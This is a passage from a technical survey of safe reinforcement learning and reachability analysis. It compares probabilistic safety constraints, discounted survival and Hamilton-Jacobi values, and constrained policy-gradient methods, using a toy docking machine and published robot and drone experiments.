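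Other papers keep the original constraint and change the solution method. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a limit on the "risk-to-go" that makes the optimal policy consistent over time, and tests it on Haviv's example. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) treats the problem of reaching a target under a safety constraint as a zero-sum game and computes its Lagrangian by value iteration. These methods can make the plan consistent with the constraint. But if the constraint concerns only whether the run has ever entered O, it still provides no basis for ranking actions after a violation.

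### Remedies and their costs

Once the flag is set, all actions have the same safety probability, so a designer can use any other criterion to choose among them, though the choice can reduce performance.

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty for each unsafe step after the first violation. For the machine that should dock quickly, let each penalty equal c steps of delay. After the repair, the total is 2.4 + 0.4c if the controller is cautious and 1.75 + 0.5c if it goes fast, so it stays cautious only if c exceeds 6.5. The designer therefore has to decide how many steps of delay are as bad as one unsafe step, which is the kind of trade-off that a limit on probability was supposed to avoid.

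A penalty of λ for each unsafe step should supplement the limit on the probability of a violation, not replace it. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues compare two policies over three steps. The first policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe, so its expected penalty is 0.3λ. The second becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2, so its expected penalty is 0.2λ. If the costs are otherwise equal, a controller that uses only the per-step penalty will choose the second policy for every positive λ, even though that policy is twice as likely to cause a violation.

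A second limit after the violation is closer to the original requirement. The designer could require that at most 17 per cent of the machines that return from a first repair enter x again. Being cautious, with a risk of 1/6, meets this limit, but going fast, with a risk of 0.2, does not. Distinguishing a first violation from a second requires a third copy of every state in the model, and limits on further violations would require still more copies. The new limit may also be impossible to meet. Without the hold action, no policy keeps the risk from w below 1/6, so a limit of 10 per cent would leave the controller without an acceptable action unless the designer also specified a fallback.

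Rewarding the system for returning to C works only if the reward depends on the time spent there. If the controller receives a bonus for every return from x to w, a cautious machine makes 0.2 returns on average before it docks, a fast one makes 0.25, and a loitering one keeps returning forever, so loitering becomes the best policy. Giving the bonus only once avoids this, but afterward all actions have equal value again. Rewarding each step in C has the same effect as penalizing each step in O. Values that depend on the distance to C, which the next section covers, can also distinguish a near miss from a serious excursion.

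The designer can also impose the bound at every state instead of only at the start. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for reaching a goal safely. Its controller minimises cost in states where some policy can meet the required probability, and prioritises raising the probability in the others. Lee and colleagues have a similar rule, which takes the least unsafe action when none is safe enough. For a machine that continues after a violation, this fallback works only if the probability refers to future violations and ignores the flag, because every action is equally unsafe once the flag is counted. If the flag is ignored, a repaired machine in w has a value of 5/6, which is below a requirement of 0.9, so the fallback makes the policy there cautious.

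This remedy can rule out good plans. The safety probability from the approach state introduced earlier is 0.967, but requiring at least 0.9 at every state would exclude every policy that starts there, because some runs pass through w, where the probability is below 0.9.

It can also make learning unstable, as Lee and colleagues show in a four-state example where the failure probability is limited to 0.85. If the current policy is to go right, going left once and right afterwards has a risk of 0.82. Left then appears acceptable and does better on the objective, so the algorithm switches to it. But always going left has a risk of 0.89, so the algorithm switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. In a larger grid test, the simple algorithm also classified unsafe policies as safe for a wide range of limits around 0.8.

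Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by keeping every earlier constraint in force, so an action that has once proved too risky stays excluded. Their algorithm applies this idea to horizons of increasing length, and in the grid test it settled on a policy without exceeding the limit. In the four-state example, the method settles on always going right, with a risk of 0.59 and a discounted cost of 3.0. A controller that could remember its first visit might go left once and right on any return. It would stay within the limit at every step, with a risk of 0.82 at the start, and its cost would be only 1.9. Lee and colleagues exclude such policies because a policy with one fixed action for each state is easier to explain.

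## Discounted and distance-based safety values

The infinite-horizon recursion for the safety probability has many solutions, so a program has to start from suitable values. The probability is also 0 at every unsafe state, so it cannot rank actions after a violation. Discounting solves the first problem and distance-based values ease the second, but with either change the value is no longer the probability of staying safe.

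### Surviving for a random time

Let O be absorbing and choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The normalised discounted safety value of a policy is

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(τ_O > 0) + γ P(τ_O > 1) + γ² P(τ_O > 2) + … ].

This is the expected discounted total of the reward 1_C, multiplied by 1 − γ so that a system that is always safe scores 1. The weights (1 − γ)γ^k add up to 1, which gives the value a direct meaning. Suppose that at each step the task ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the system does. The number of steps T that the system has to survive is then k with probability (1 − γ)γ^k. This is a geometric distribution with mean γ/(1 − γ), and

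V_γ(s) = P(τ_O > T).

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues.

The highest achievable value satisfies

V_γ(s) = 1_C(s) × [ (1 − γ) + γ max_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V_γ(s′) ].

If two candidate functions differ by at most r at every state, one discounted update leaves them at most γr apart. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and iteration converges to it from any start. Without discounting, the difference can stay at r forever. For a docked machine, the discounted equation is V(d) = (1 − γ) + γV(d), whose only solution is V(d) = 1, whereas any number satisfies the undiscounted equation.

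A machine in w that is always cautious scores (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − 0.4γ), one that goes fast scores 1 − 0.2γ, and one that always loiters scores (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.95γ):

| γ | Mean horizon (steps) | cautious | fast | loiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.952 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.909 | 0.867 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.836 | 0.802 | 0.168 |
| limit as γ → 1 | ∞ | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0 |

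When γ is below 2/3, loitering scores highest, although its probability of staying safe forever is 0. Loitering also scored highest with fixed horizons of one or two steps, but with discounting a stationary policy is optimal, because the task is equally likely to end at every step.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the model. If loitering carried a risk of one in 10,000 per step, it would score higher than being cautious for every γ below about 0.9995. At γ = 0.99, loitering would score 0.990 and being cautious 0.836. That ranking is right for a task of about 100 steps but wrong for a machine that has to run indefinitely. In any finite model, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 and also has the highest safety probability.

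Raising γ increases the number of updates a program needs to be sure of cutting the initial error by a factor of 100, from 44 at γ = 0.9 to 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999.

### Why discounted survival is optimistic

V_γ is never below the safety probability, because each P(τ_O > k) is at least P(τ_O = ∞). It can be higher because a run that is still safe when the task ends counts as a success, even if it would have failed later. For the cautious machine, the excess is close to (1 − γ) × 5/18 when γ is near 1, where 5/18 is the bias from the average-reward equations. The shortfall 1 − V_γ equals the expected value of γ^τ_O, so at γ = 0.9 a violation at step 100 has about 0.00003 times the weight of an immediate one.

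With a requirement of 0.85, w therefore wrongly passes at γ = 0.9, as it did when the undiscounted recursion stopped after three steps. Only a requirement of 1 avoids this error. In a finite model, V_γ(s) = 1 exactly when some policy is safe with certainty, so the states that score exactly 1 form K_1 for every γ. Testing for a score of exactly 1 is numerically fragile, since the leaky dock, which is sure to fail eventually, scores 0.9999 at γ = 0.99.

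When the task is to reach a goal, the error has the opposite sign. If the machine has to dock before the random time runs out, a run that is still undecided at the end counts as a failure. Being cautious scores 0.5γ/(1 − 0.4γ) and going fast scores 0.8γ, so going fast scores higher for every γ below 0.9375. Discounting therefore biases the controller toward speed here, rather than toward the delay it favors when the controller only has to stay safe.

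### The worst distance along a run

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory named after the partial differential equation it solves in continuous time, replaces probability with distance. Let m(s) be the signed distance from s to the boundary of C, positive inside C and negative in O. The value M(s) is the lowest m along the run when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst within known bounds. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, define it with the opposite sign, as the largest violation along the run. In discrete time it satisfies

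M(s) = min{ m(s), max_a min_{s′} M(s′) },

where s′ ranges over the next states that some allowed disturbance can produce after action a. As in the games of Ding and colleagues, the disturbance may react to the controller's current action. It has no access to future ones.

If M(s) is positive, the controller can keep the system inside C against every allowed disturbance, and if it is negative, the worst disturbance forces the system out of C. The size of M(s) is a margin in the same units as m. If m is in metres, a value of 0.3 means that 0.3 metres of margin remain even under the worst sequence of gusts, however rare that sequence is.

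For the machine, if m is 1 in w and d and −1 in x, then M(d) = 1, but M(w) = −1 under every action, because every action in w can lead to x. The set of states with positive value is {d}, which is K_1. The sets match because, in a finite model, worst-case safety is equivalent to safety with probability 1 when the allowed disturbances are exactly those with positive probability. The method does not measure safety probabilities below 1, and it gives loitering and being cautious the same value.

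Ganai and colleagues list this conservatism as a limitation and suggest that it is often more reasonable to treat the dynamics as random. They also note that the grid-based method has been applied in practice only up to six state dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has 10¹² points. A linear program for the safety probability on the same grid would grow in the same way.

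The equation for M also has spurious solutions. Any constant at or below the lowest value of m solves it, because the minimum then always equals that constant. The correct value is the greatest solution that nowhere exceeds m, and iterating from m converges to it under conditions like those for the safety recursion.

### Values at unsafe states

The safety probability is 0 everywhere in O, but M(s) is at most m(s), so it reflects how deep s is inside O. A vehicle 0.1 metres off the road can have a value of −0.1, while one 2 metres off has a value of at most −2.

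This gives the controller a limited reason to act well after a violation. Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres off the road and can move a metre farther away, stay where it is, or move a metre back. Moving farther away lowers the run's minimum to −3. Staying and moving back both leave it at −2, because the minimum includes the present position. These two actions therefore tie, whereas all three tie under the safety probability.

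The controller can break this tie by comparing the values of the next states, which are −3, −2 and −1, instead of the values of the whole run from the present state. A program that learns a value for each state-action pair normally stores the whole-run values, so its designer has to add this rule. Even then, the value depends only on the worst moment, not on how long the vehicle stays off the road or how often it leaves.

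### Discounting a minimum

The undiscounted equation for M is not a contraction, which makes it awkward for reinforcement learning. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version for systems without disturbances:

M_γ(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min{ m(s), max_a M_γ(s′) }.

With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends and only the present margin counts. Otherwise, the lower of the present margin and the future value counts. If the next state is random and the update averages over it, setting m = 1_C turns this equation into the equation for discounted survival. The two kinds of value therefore share a discounted update but differ in how they score a state and how they handle uncertainty about the next state.

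They also share the error of sometimes classifying unsafe states as safe. Suppose a vehicle is 1 metre inside the boundary, will be 0.1 metres outside at the next step whatever it does, and will stay there. At γ = 0.9 its value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, which is positive even though the vehicle cannot avoid leaving. If the vehicle ended up 0.2 metres outside, the value would be −0.08 and the sign would be correct. The estimated safe set therefore depends on how the designer scores distance from the boundary, while the sign of the undiscounted value does not.

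The first term is at least the minimum in the second, so M_γ is never below M, and the discounted set always contains the true one. It never includes a state that is already in O, where M_γ(s) is at most m(s). The only states it wrongly includes are those in C from which a violation is unavoidable. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the approximation of Fisac and colleagues as conservative, but the approximation errs by classifying unsafe states as safe.

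Hsu and colleagues extended the update to reaching a goal while staying safe. Let q(s) be the signed distance to the boundary of R, positive inside R. With signs chosen so that success is positive (they use negative), their equation is

W_γ(s) = (1 − γ) min{ q(s), m(s) } + γ min{ m(s), max{ q(s), max_a W_γ(s′) } }.

A single equation has to cover both reaching the goal and staying safe until then, because solving for each separately and intersecting the results can give the wrong set of states. The intersection can include states from which the controller can reach the goal or stay safe, but not both. It can also leave out states from which the controller cannot stay safe forever but can reach the goal before safety fails, which is all the task requires.

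If the episode ends before the system reaches R, the first term is negative, so an unfinished run counts against the state. Hsu and colleagues prove that the estimated set is therefore never larger than the true set, that it grows as γ rises, and that under mild conditions it approaches the true set as γ tends to 1.

However, the set of states that the discounted equation accepts can be far too small. Suppose a robot in open space moves up to 1 metre per step towards a target 2 metres wide. It can reach the target from any distance, but among starting points a whole number of metres from the target's edge, the equation accepts only those within 3 metres at γ = 0.9 and 12 metres at γ = 0.99. An engineer can trust a positive value, but a negative value is little evidence that the robot will fail.

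The guarantee holds for the exact solution but not for a neural network trained to approximate it. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a network predicted success where its own policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6 per cent for a simple car model with a high turning rate, 7.9 per cent for the same model with a low turning rate, 20 per cent for a lunar lander with six state variables, and 23.3 per cent for a game between two cars. They therefore simulate the learned policy from the current state and use the outcome instead of the network's prediction. With an accurate simulator and no disturbances, this removes false successes by construction, although it still rejects some states from which a better policy would succeed.

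### How far the sets grow

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had already used discounting to obtain a contraction in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018). Their method approximates a reachable set by the unique fixed point of a discounted update, and it converges from any initial guess. The discount factor is γ = exp(−λΔt), where λ is the discount rate and Δt is the time step, so λ = 0 means no discounting.

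In their 2026 paper, Omidi and colleagues compare this method with the average-reward linear program on the inverted pendulum, using the same grid for both. The time step is 0.1 seconds, so the rates they tested correspond to these discount factors:

| Discount rate λ | γ | Estimated safe set compared with K_1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | closest match |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | slightly too large |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | slightly too large |
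| 0.3 | 0.970 | more clearly too large |

The extra states are errors that overstate safety, because in the gridded model every policy has some chance of leaving C from them. The comparison does not measure that chance. A state just outside K_1 may have a safety probability of 0.99 or of 0.1. An engineer who needs a probability of 0.95 may be able to accept some of the extra states, but cannot tell which ones from the discounted margin.

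The best match came from λ = 0, where the update is no longer guaranteed to be a contraction. A positive λ makes the method converge from any starting point but gives a less accurate answer, so a user has to choose between guaranteed convergence and accuracy, or lower λ gradually.

The 2025 paper by Omidi and colleagues also compares run times on the pendulum and the double integrator. They solved the average-reward problem as one linear program and the discounted problem by value iteration. The linear program's run time grew much more slowly with the number of grid points. Value iteration took about as long at every discount rate, so stronger discounting did not make it noticeably faster in these tests.

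They conclude that the linear program is significantly faster than the value iteration methods typically used for discounted problems. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the run time of value iteration depends on its starting values, stopping rule and code, while the linear program ran on a commercial solver. Neither paper reports run times for the deletion procedure, which is the natural alternative when only K_1 is needed.

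The two methods also compute different quantities. The linear program gives safety probabilities, but not how close a safe run comes to the boundary. The discounted method gives a distance under the worst disturbance, and therefore a single set, but no probabilities. Their results agree only at K_1, and only when the discounting is negligible.

### Discounting without moving the boundary

Contraction does not have to distort the set. Li and colleagues (2022) multiply the future value by γ instead of mixing it with the present one:

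W(s) = min{ m(s), max{ q(s), γ max_a min_{s′} W(s′) } }.

Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so W(s) is positive exactly when the controller can reach R safely against the worst disturbance. The update is still a contraction with factor γ. The set where W is positive is exact for 0 < γ < 1. Their theorem also includes γ = 0, but it fails there because everything after the present step vanishes.

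The robot in open space now has a positive value at every distance, but the value shrinks as the time to the target grows. If the robot needs 100 steps to reach the centre, its value at γ = 0.9 is 0.9^100, about 0.00003. With a neural network whose error is 0.001, this value is indistinguishable from failure, so in practice γ still has to be close to 1 for long tasks.

For problems that only require staying safe, Li and colleagues set q to −1 everywhere, which removes the goal. The value is then exactly 0 at states from which the controller can stay safe forever and negative at all others. The vehicle that was about to end up 0.1 metres outside now correctly has a negative value, −0.09 at γ = 0.9. But all safe states are exactly at the threshold, so small errors matter. If the same violation were 100 steps away, the value would be about −0.000003, and a tiny numerical error could put the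 state on the wrong side. The value also no longer shows how much room a safe state has.

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026) obtain the same result for continuous time in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*. They multiply the distances at time t by exp(−γt), where γ is now a rate, and prove that every positive rate gives the exact reach-avoid set. Their proof needs the target and the constraint set to be open, meaning that neither includes its boundary. They note that a contraction also allows a warm start, in which a program saves time by starting from the solution of a similar problem.

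A system that reaches its target may not stay there, so their paper adds a second problem, in which the system must remain in the constraint set forever and settle into a part of the target where it can stay despite any disturbance. They first find the states from which the system can settle, then the states from which it can safely reach those.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, treat the simpler problem of reaching a target without disturbances. They start from an existing discounted value with the correct sign and derive an update for it that reinforcement learning can use. Each update over a step of length σ shrinks the error by a factor of exp(−λσ), so shorter steps reduce the error less per update. They prove that the update and the differential equation have the same solution.

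The inequality in their result has to be strict when there is no time limit. A state from which the controller can never reach the target has value 0, because the discounted distance tends to 0, while states that can reach the target have negative values. The paper gives the condition as "at most 0" in one place and "below 0" in another, and only the second is correct in this case.

The errors of the various formulations for γ between 0 and 1 are:

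| Value | Estimated set |
|---|---|
| Discounted survival, level δ below 1 | never too small, can be too large |
| Discounted survival, level 1 | exact in a finite model |
| Safety update of Fisac and colleagues | never too small, can be too large |
| Method of Akametalu and colleagues | too large in the pendulum tests |
| Reach-avoid update of Hsu and colleagues | never too large, can be too small |
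| Li and colleagues (2022 and 2026), El-Hajj and colleagues | exact |

These results describe exact solutions. Errors from a grid or a neural network come on top and can go either way.

### One equation for several tasks

The earlier recursions needed separate starting values for staying safe, reaching a goal by a deadline and being at the goal at the deadline. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) combines these tasks for distance-based values over a finite horizon. In its general task, the system succeeds if it reaches a target by the deadline or is in a separate terminal set at the deadline, and it must satisfy the constraints until it succeeds. If there is no target and the terminal set is large enough, the task is to stay safe. If the terminal set lies within the target at the deadline, the task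 is the ordinary reach-avoid task.

All of these tasks use the same differential equation, and only the condition at the deadline differs. Changing that condition also allows a task such as "dock safely, or still be operating safely at the deadline". The targets and constraints may move, and the value is positive when the controller can succeed despite the worst disturbance. The answer is exact because there is no discounting, but the value depends on the time left.

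Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine safety with an ordinary reward. Without the disturbance, their equation for a state-action pair is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), m(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)], Y(s, a) },

where Y is the discounted safety value of the policy that Q currently recommends. The second minimum caps the task value at the safety value, so a large reward cannot compensate for a poor margin. For this comparison the designer has to put rewards and distances on a common scale, which the paper does with a scaling function.

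The update is a contraction in Q if Y stays fixed, and the equation for Y is a contraction if the policy stays fixed. Rao and colleagues could not prove that the two together form a contraction. A tiny change in Q can change which action is best, and Y then jumps. They therefore update Y faster than Q, so that the safety value has nearly settled before the policy changes. In their simulated control tasks, the trained policies had almost no violations.

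Their safety value applies the update of Fisac and colleagues to random transitions, so it averages over the next state. As a result, a state can have Y at or above 0 in the limit as γ tends to 1 even if the policy sometimes leads from it to a violation. They nevertheless describe the states with Y at or above 0 in this limit as those from which the policy keeps the system safe. For the machine with margins of 1 in w and d and −1 in x, the cautious policy's value at w tends to 2/3, although one run in six ends in a violation. If x had a margin of −10, the same policy's value would be −0.83.

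When every state in C has a margin of 1 and every state in O has a margin of −c, the value tends to p − c(1 − p), where p is the policy's safety probability. This limit is nonnegative exactly when p is at least c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 9. A designer who wants a threshold of δ can therefore set c to δ/(1 − δ), but can't set the threshold this way with real distances, because they vary from state to state.

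## Learning policies that meet a safety probability

The calculations for the machine so far used its transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning program usually lacks these and must learn from runs alone. After 1,000 runs, it can estimate a policy's safety probability from the share of runs without a violation, but this estimate alone does not show how to change the policy. Most programs therefore use the cumulative constraint instead, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps.

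### Counting unsafe steps

In large problems the policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters θ determine the probability π_θ(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts θ in small updates to raise the expected total reward. The standard formulas for these updates, called policy gradients, weight each action by the rewards that follow it. They also work for a count of unsafe steps, because the count adds up over the run as rewards do.

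The count limits the probability of a violation through the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a run of N steps,

P(τ_O ≤ N) ≤ P(s_0 ∈ O) + … + P(s_N ∈ O) = E[number of unsafe steps].

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ′, the probability of a violation is therefore also at most δ′.

The bound can be much higher than the probability of a violation. With repairs, the always-cautious machine has 0.4 unsafe steps on average, but its probability of a violation is only 1/6, so the bound is 2.4 times that probability. A factor of 2 arises because each visit to x lasts two steps on average, the mean time for a repair. Repeat visits account for the remaining factor of 1.2.

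This slack can greatly reduce performance. Suppose the hold action is available and docking after a repair counts as a success. If the designer tolerates a violation probability of 0.2, the machine can always be cautious and dock with certainty. If the designer instead limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.2, the machine docks with probability at most 0.5, for example by being cautious once and holding from then on.

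The count also depends on what happens after a violation. If x is permanent, the always-cautious machine spends an average of about 167 of its first 1,000 steps in x, and the bound is useless. Counting only the first violation, using the extra bits described in the opening section, makes the bound tight.

### A tighter limit on the count

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, guarantee a required safety probability δ by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. They require the average share of safe steps to be at least 1 − ε/(N + 1), where ε = 1 − δ is the tolerated risk. A run has N + 1 states, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε, and by the union bound the safety probability is at least δ.

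For tasks without a fixed end they discount the count and require

E[ 1_O(s_0) + γ 1_O(s_1) + γ² 1_O(s_2) + … ] ≤ γ^N ε.

This guarantees safety only up to step N, because every unsafe step until then has a weight of at least γ^N. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.037 for N = 100 and about 0.000004 for N = 1,000. Guaranteeing safety for many steps therefore requires a very strict limit, which perhaps no policy can meet.

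Paternain and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. It improves the policy for the reward plus a bonus of λ for every safe step, then raises λ if the policy falls short of the safety requirement and lowers it otherwise. They prove that the best λ recovers the optimal value of the constrained problem, provided that the controller can use any policy and that some policy exceeds the requirement. If the policy is a neural network, the error is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating arbitrary policies. The designer can therefore specify the requirement and let the algorithm find λ. The proof that the algorithm converges also assumes that each policy update comes close to the best policy for the current λ, which gradient methods do not guarantee.

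### A gradient for the safety probability

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived an explicit formula for the gradient of the safety probability itself, which removed the need for a count. To their knowledge, it was the first such formula.

The probability of a run is the product of the probability of its starting state, the action probabilities π_θ(a_t | s_t) and the transition probabilities. Let G be 1 if the run is safe and 0 if not. The gradient of E[G] equals the expected value of G times the gradient of the logarithm of the run's probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with π_θ depend on θ. The unknown transition probabilities therefore drop out:

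∇_θ P(τ_O > N) = E[ G × Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

A program can estimate the right-hand side by running the policy and averaging over runs. If a run contains a violation, G is 0 and the run contributes nothing. So early in training, when few runs are safe, the program gets almost no information about how to make the policy safer.

The estimate is also noisy. Suppose the machine is in w with one step left and tosses a fair coin to choose between being cautious and loitering. Raising the probability of being cautious lowers the safety probability at a rate of 0.05, because being cautious is safe with probability 0.9 and loitering with probability 0.95. The sampled gradient is 2 after a safe cautious step, −2 after a safe loitering step and 0 after a violation. Its average is −0.05, but it takes about 5,900 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.025.

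*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that covers any bounded function of a run and lets the program subtract a baseline from G. The baseline may depend on the history but not on the current action, so subtracting it leaves the average unchanged. With a baseline of 0.925, the machine's overall safety probability, about 440 runs are enough.

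In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues reduce the noise in another way. At step t they replace G with

b_t × q(s_t, a_t),

where b_t is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of staying safe for the remaining steps after taking action a_t. A run that ends in a violation now contributes through its earlier steps. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a model with a violation flag, in which the only reward is 1 at the end of a safe run. After a violation b_t is 0, so the gradient ignores all later actions, just as the exact safety probability does.

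The program has to learn q, and errors in q bias the gradient. In a navigation task with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues modelled q as a function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with only two learned parameters. Training with this model of q converged faster and varied less between runs. They note that their theorem about lower variance covers only the weights, not the full gradient.

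They also use a primal-dual algorithm. After each run, they update λ by the rule

λ ← max{ 0, λ − η (G − δ) },

with a small step size η. For δ = 0.95, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and a safe run lowers it by 0.05η, so λ is stable on average when one run in 20 has a violation.

They prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies that training produces, is at least δ in the long run. The proof assumes that each policy update nearly maximises the combined objective, but in their experiments each update is a single gradient step.

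The last policy learned may not meet the required safety probability even if the policies meet it on average. For the machine with the hold action, a permanent x and δ = 0.9, λ would hover around 5. Below 5 the program makes the machine always act cautiously, with a safety probability of 0.833, and above 5 it makes the machine hold forever. The program would choose caution in 60 per cent of the rounds and holding in 40 per cent, which gives an average safety probability of 0.9. But the final policy would be either too risky or unable to dock. The designer could instead use a mixed policy by storing all the policies and drawing one at random before each run.

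### How much the direct constraint gains

Chen and colleagues compare the best expected reward under a required safety probability, J_prob, with the best under the tightened count, J_count. If the parameters can represent every policy, then

J_count ≤ J_prob ≤ J_count + λ̂ ε N/(N + 1),

where λ̂ is the Lagrange multiplier of the requirement on the average share of safe steps. The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the tightened count also has the required safety probability. For the right one, they loosen the required share from 1 − ε/(N + 1) to 1 − ε. Every policy with a safety probability of at least δ meets this looser requirement, and λ̂ limits how much reward the loosening can add.

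The upper bound is loose for long tasks. One unsafe step changes the average share by only 1/(N + 1), so λ̂ tends to grow with N. For the machine with repairs and the hold action, raising the limit increases the docking probability by 2.5 per unsafe step, so λ̂ is about 2.5(N + 1). At ε = 0.2, the bound therefore allows a gap of about 0.5N, but the actual gap is 0.5.

In the navigation task, policies trained for the safety probability earned more reward at the same level of safety than policies trained with the count. Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout its descent, with a required safety probability of 0.95. They averaged the results over ten training runs:

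| Training method | Safe landings |
|---|---|
| no constraint | 84.3% |
| limit on the count | 89.0% |
| safety probability, using G | 93.3% |
| safety probability, using q | 95.3% |

Only the last method met the requirement on average. However, the table does not compare solutions to both problems. A policy that met the tightened limit on the count would be safe in at least 95 per cent of runs, so a result of 89 per cent means that either the limit used was looser or training failed to meet it.

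Results were similar on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots for testing safe learning. In CarGoal1 the average return was 14.6 with the safety probability and 7.9 with the count, and the average safety scores were 99 and 89 per cent. The reported mean and spread of the safety scores for the count are consistent with nine training runs scoring about 99 and one scoring 0, so the difference in safety may come from a single failed run. In PointGoal1 the average returns were 6.8 and 5.6, each with a standard deviation of about 6, so the difference is too small to show which did better.

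### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues applied constrained learning to two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their method also aims to keep the policy safe during training, which a primal-dual algorithm does not guarantee.

Let V_0(θ) be the negative of the expected reward and V_1(θ) the amount by which the policy misses the constraint, so that the policy meets the constraint when V_1 ≤ 0. For a required safety probability, V_1 = δ − P(τ_O > N). At each update the algorithm chooses a direction ξ that

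minimises |ξ + ∇V_0|² subject to αV_1 + ∇V_1 · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

and moves θ by h times ξ. Without the constraint, ξ would be the direction that improves the reward fastest. If V_1 is well below 0, the update may use up some of the margin. At the limit it may not make the policy less safe, and beyond the limit it must make the policy safer. The squared term guards against steps so long that the gradient no longer predicts their effect.

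The program has to estimate V_0, V_1 and their gradients from runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that, over K updates, with probability at least 1 − Kp,

V_1(θ_t) ≤ (1 − αh)^t V_1(θ_0) + c for every t up to K

if the initial policy is unsafe and the step size h is constant. If the initial policy is safe, V_1(θ_t) never exceeds c. Here p is the chance that the sampling error at one update is larger than planned. The margin c covers the bias of the estimates and their sampling error, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. A designer who wants no violation of the constraint at all can tighten the requirement by c.

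For a network with 100,000 parameters whose sampled gradient components lie between −1 and 1, the formula requires about 400 million runs per update to reach a sampling error of 0.1 with p = 0.001. The experiments used between 2,048 and 8,192 parallel simulations, each for 24 or 32 steps per update. The paper acknowledges that the experiments do not meet the condition on the number of runs or the one on the step size.

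The chosen settings also weaken the bound for the humanoid. With α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, each update multiplies the initial violation allowed by the bound by 0.99999. The squatting task took about 6,000 updates, which leaves 94 per cent of the initial violation in the bound. For the drone, with α = 0.1 and h = 0.15, the initial violation's contribution becomes negligible within a few hundred updates.

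Mestres and colleagues' theory covers the safety probability directly, but they did not train the robots on it. Learning tended to stall, possibly because each run gives only one yes or no. They instead used a version of the count in which an unsafe step receives a penalty of 1 − ε/(N + 1) and a safe step receives a credit of at most ε/(N + 1), with less credit near the boundary. The humanoid's runs lasted ten seconds, or 500 decisions, with ε = 0.1, so one unsafe step cancels the credit from at least 4,999 safe steps, or about ten full runs.

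Without discounting, meeting this constraint guarantees the required safety probability. With discounting, their bound on the risk rises from ε to κε, where

κ = (1 − γ^{N+1}) / ((N + 1)(1 − γ)γ^N).

Training used γ = 0.99 because it worked better in practice. For 500 decisions κ is about 30, so the bound on the humanoid's risk is 3. For the drone, with 1,000 decisions and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 115. Both bounds exceed 1, so they don't limit the probability of a violation. The training program estimates the constraint from short segments of runs at different stages. This probably gives late violations more weight than the formula does, but the theorem does not cover that estimate. Evidence for the robots' safety therefore has to come from the trials.

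These were the constraints:

| Task | Constraint set | ε |
|---|---|---|
| walking | base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure within the feet's support area | 0.1 |
| squatting | base at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 |
| crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 |
| drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 |

In simulation, the method led to safety violations in far fewer runs than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, trained without a safety constraint. On the walking task, the two eventually earned comparable rewards. On the squatting task, the method was safer than a primal-dual version of PPO and performed similarly. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did as well when the penalty was right, but the right penalty depended on the task. For the drone, plain PPO already included safety penalties, and raising them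 made its training unstable.

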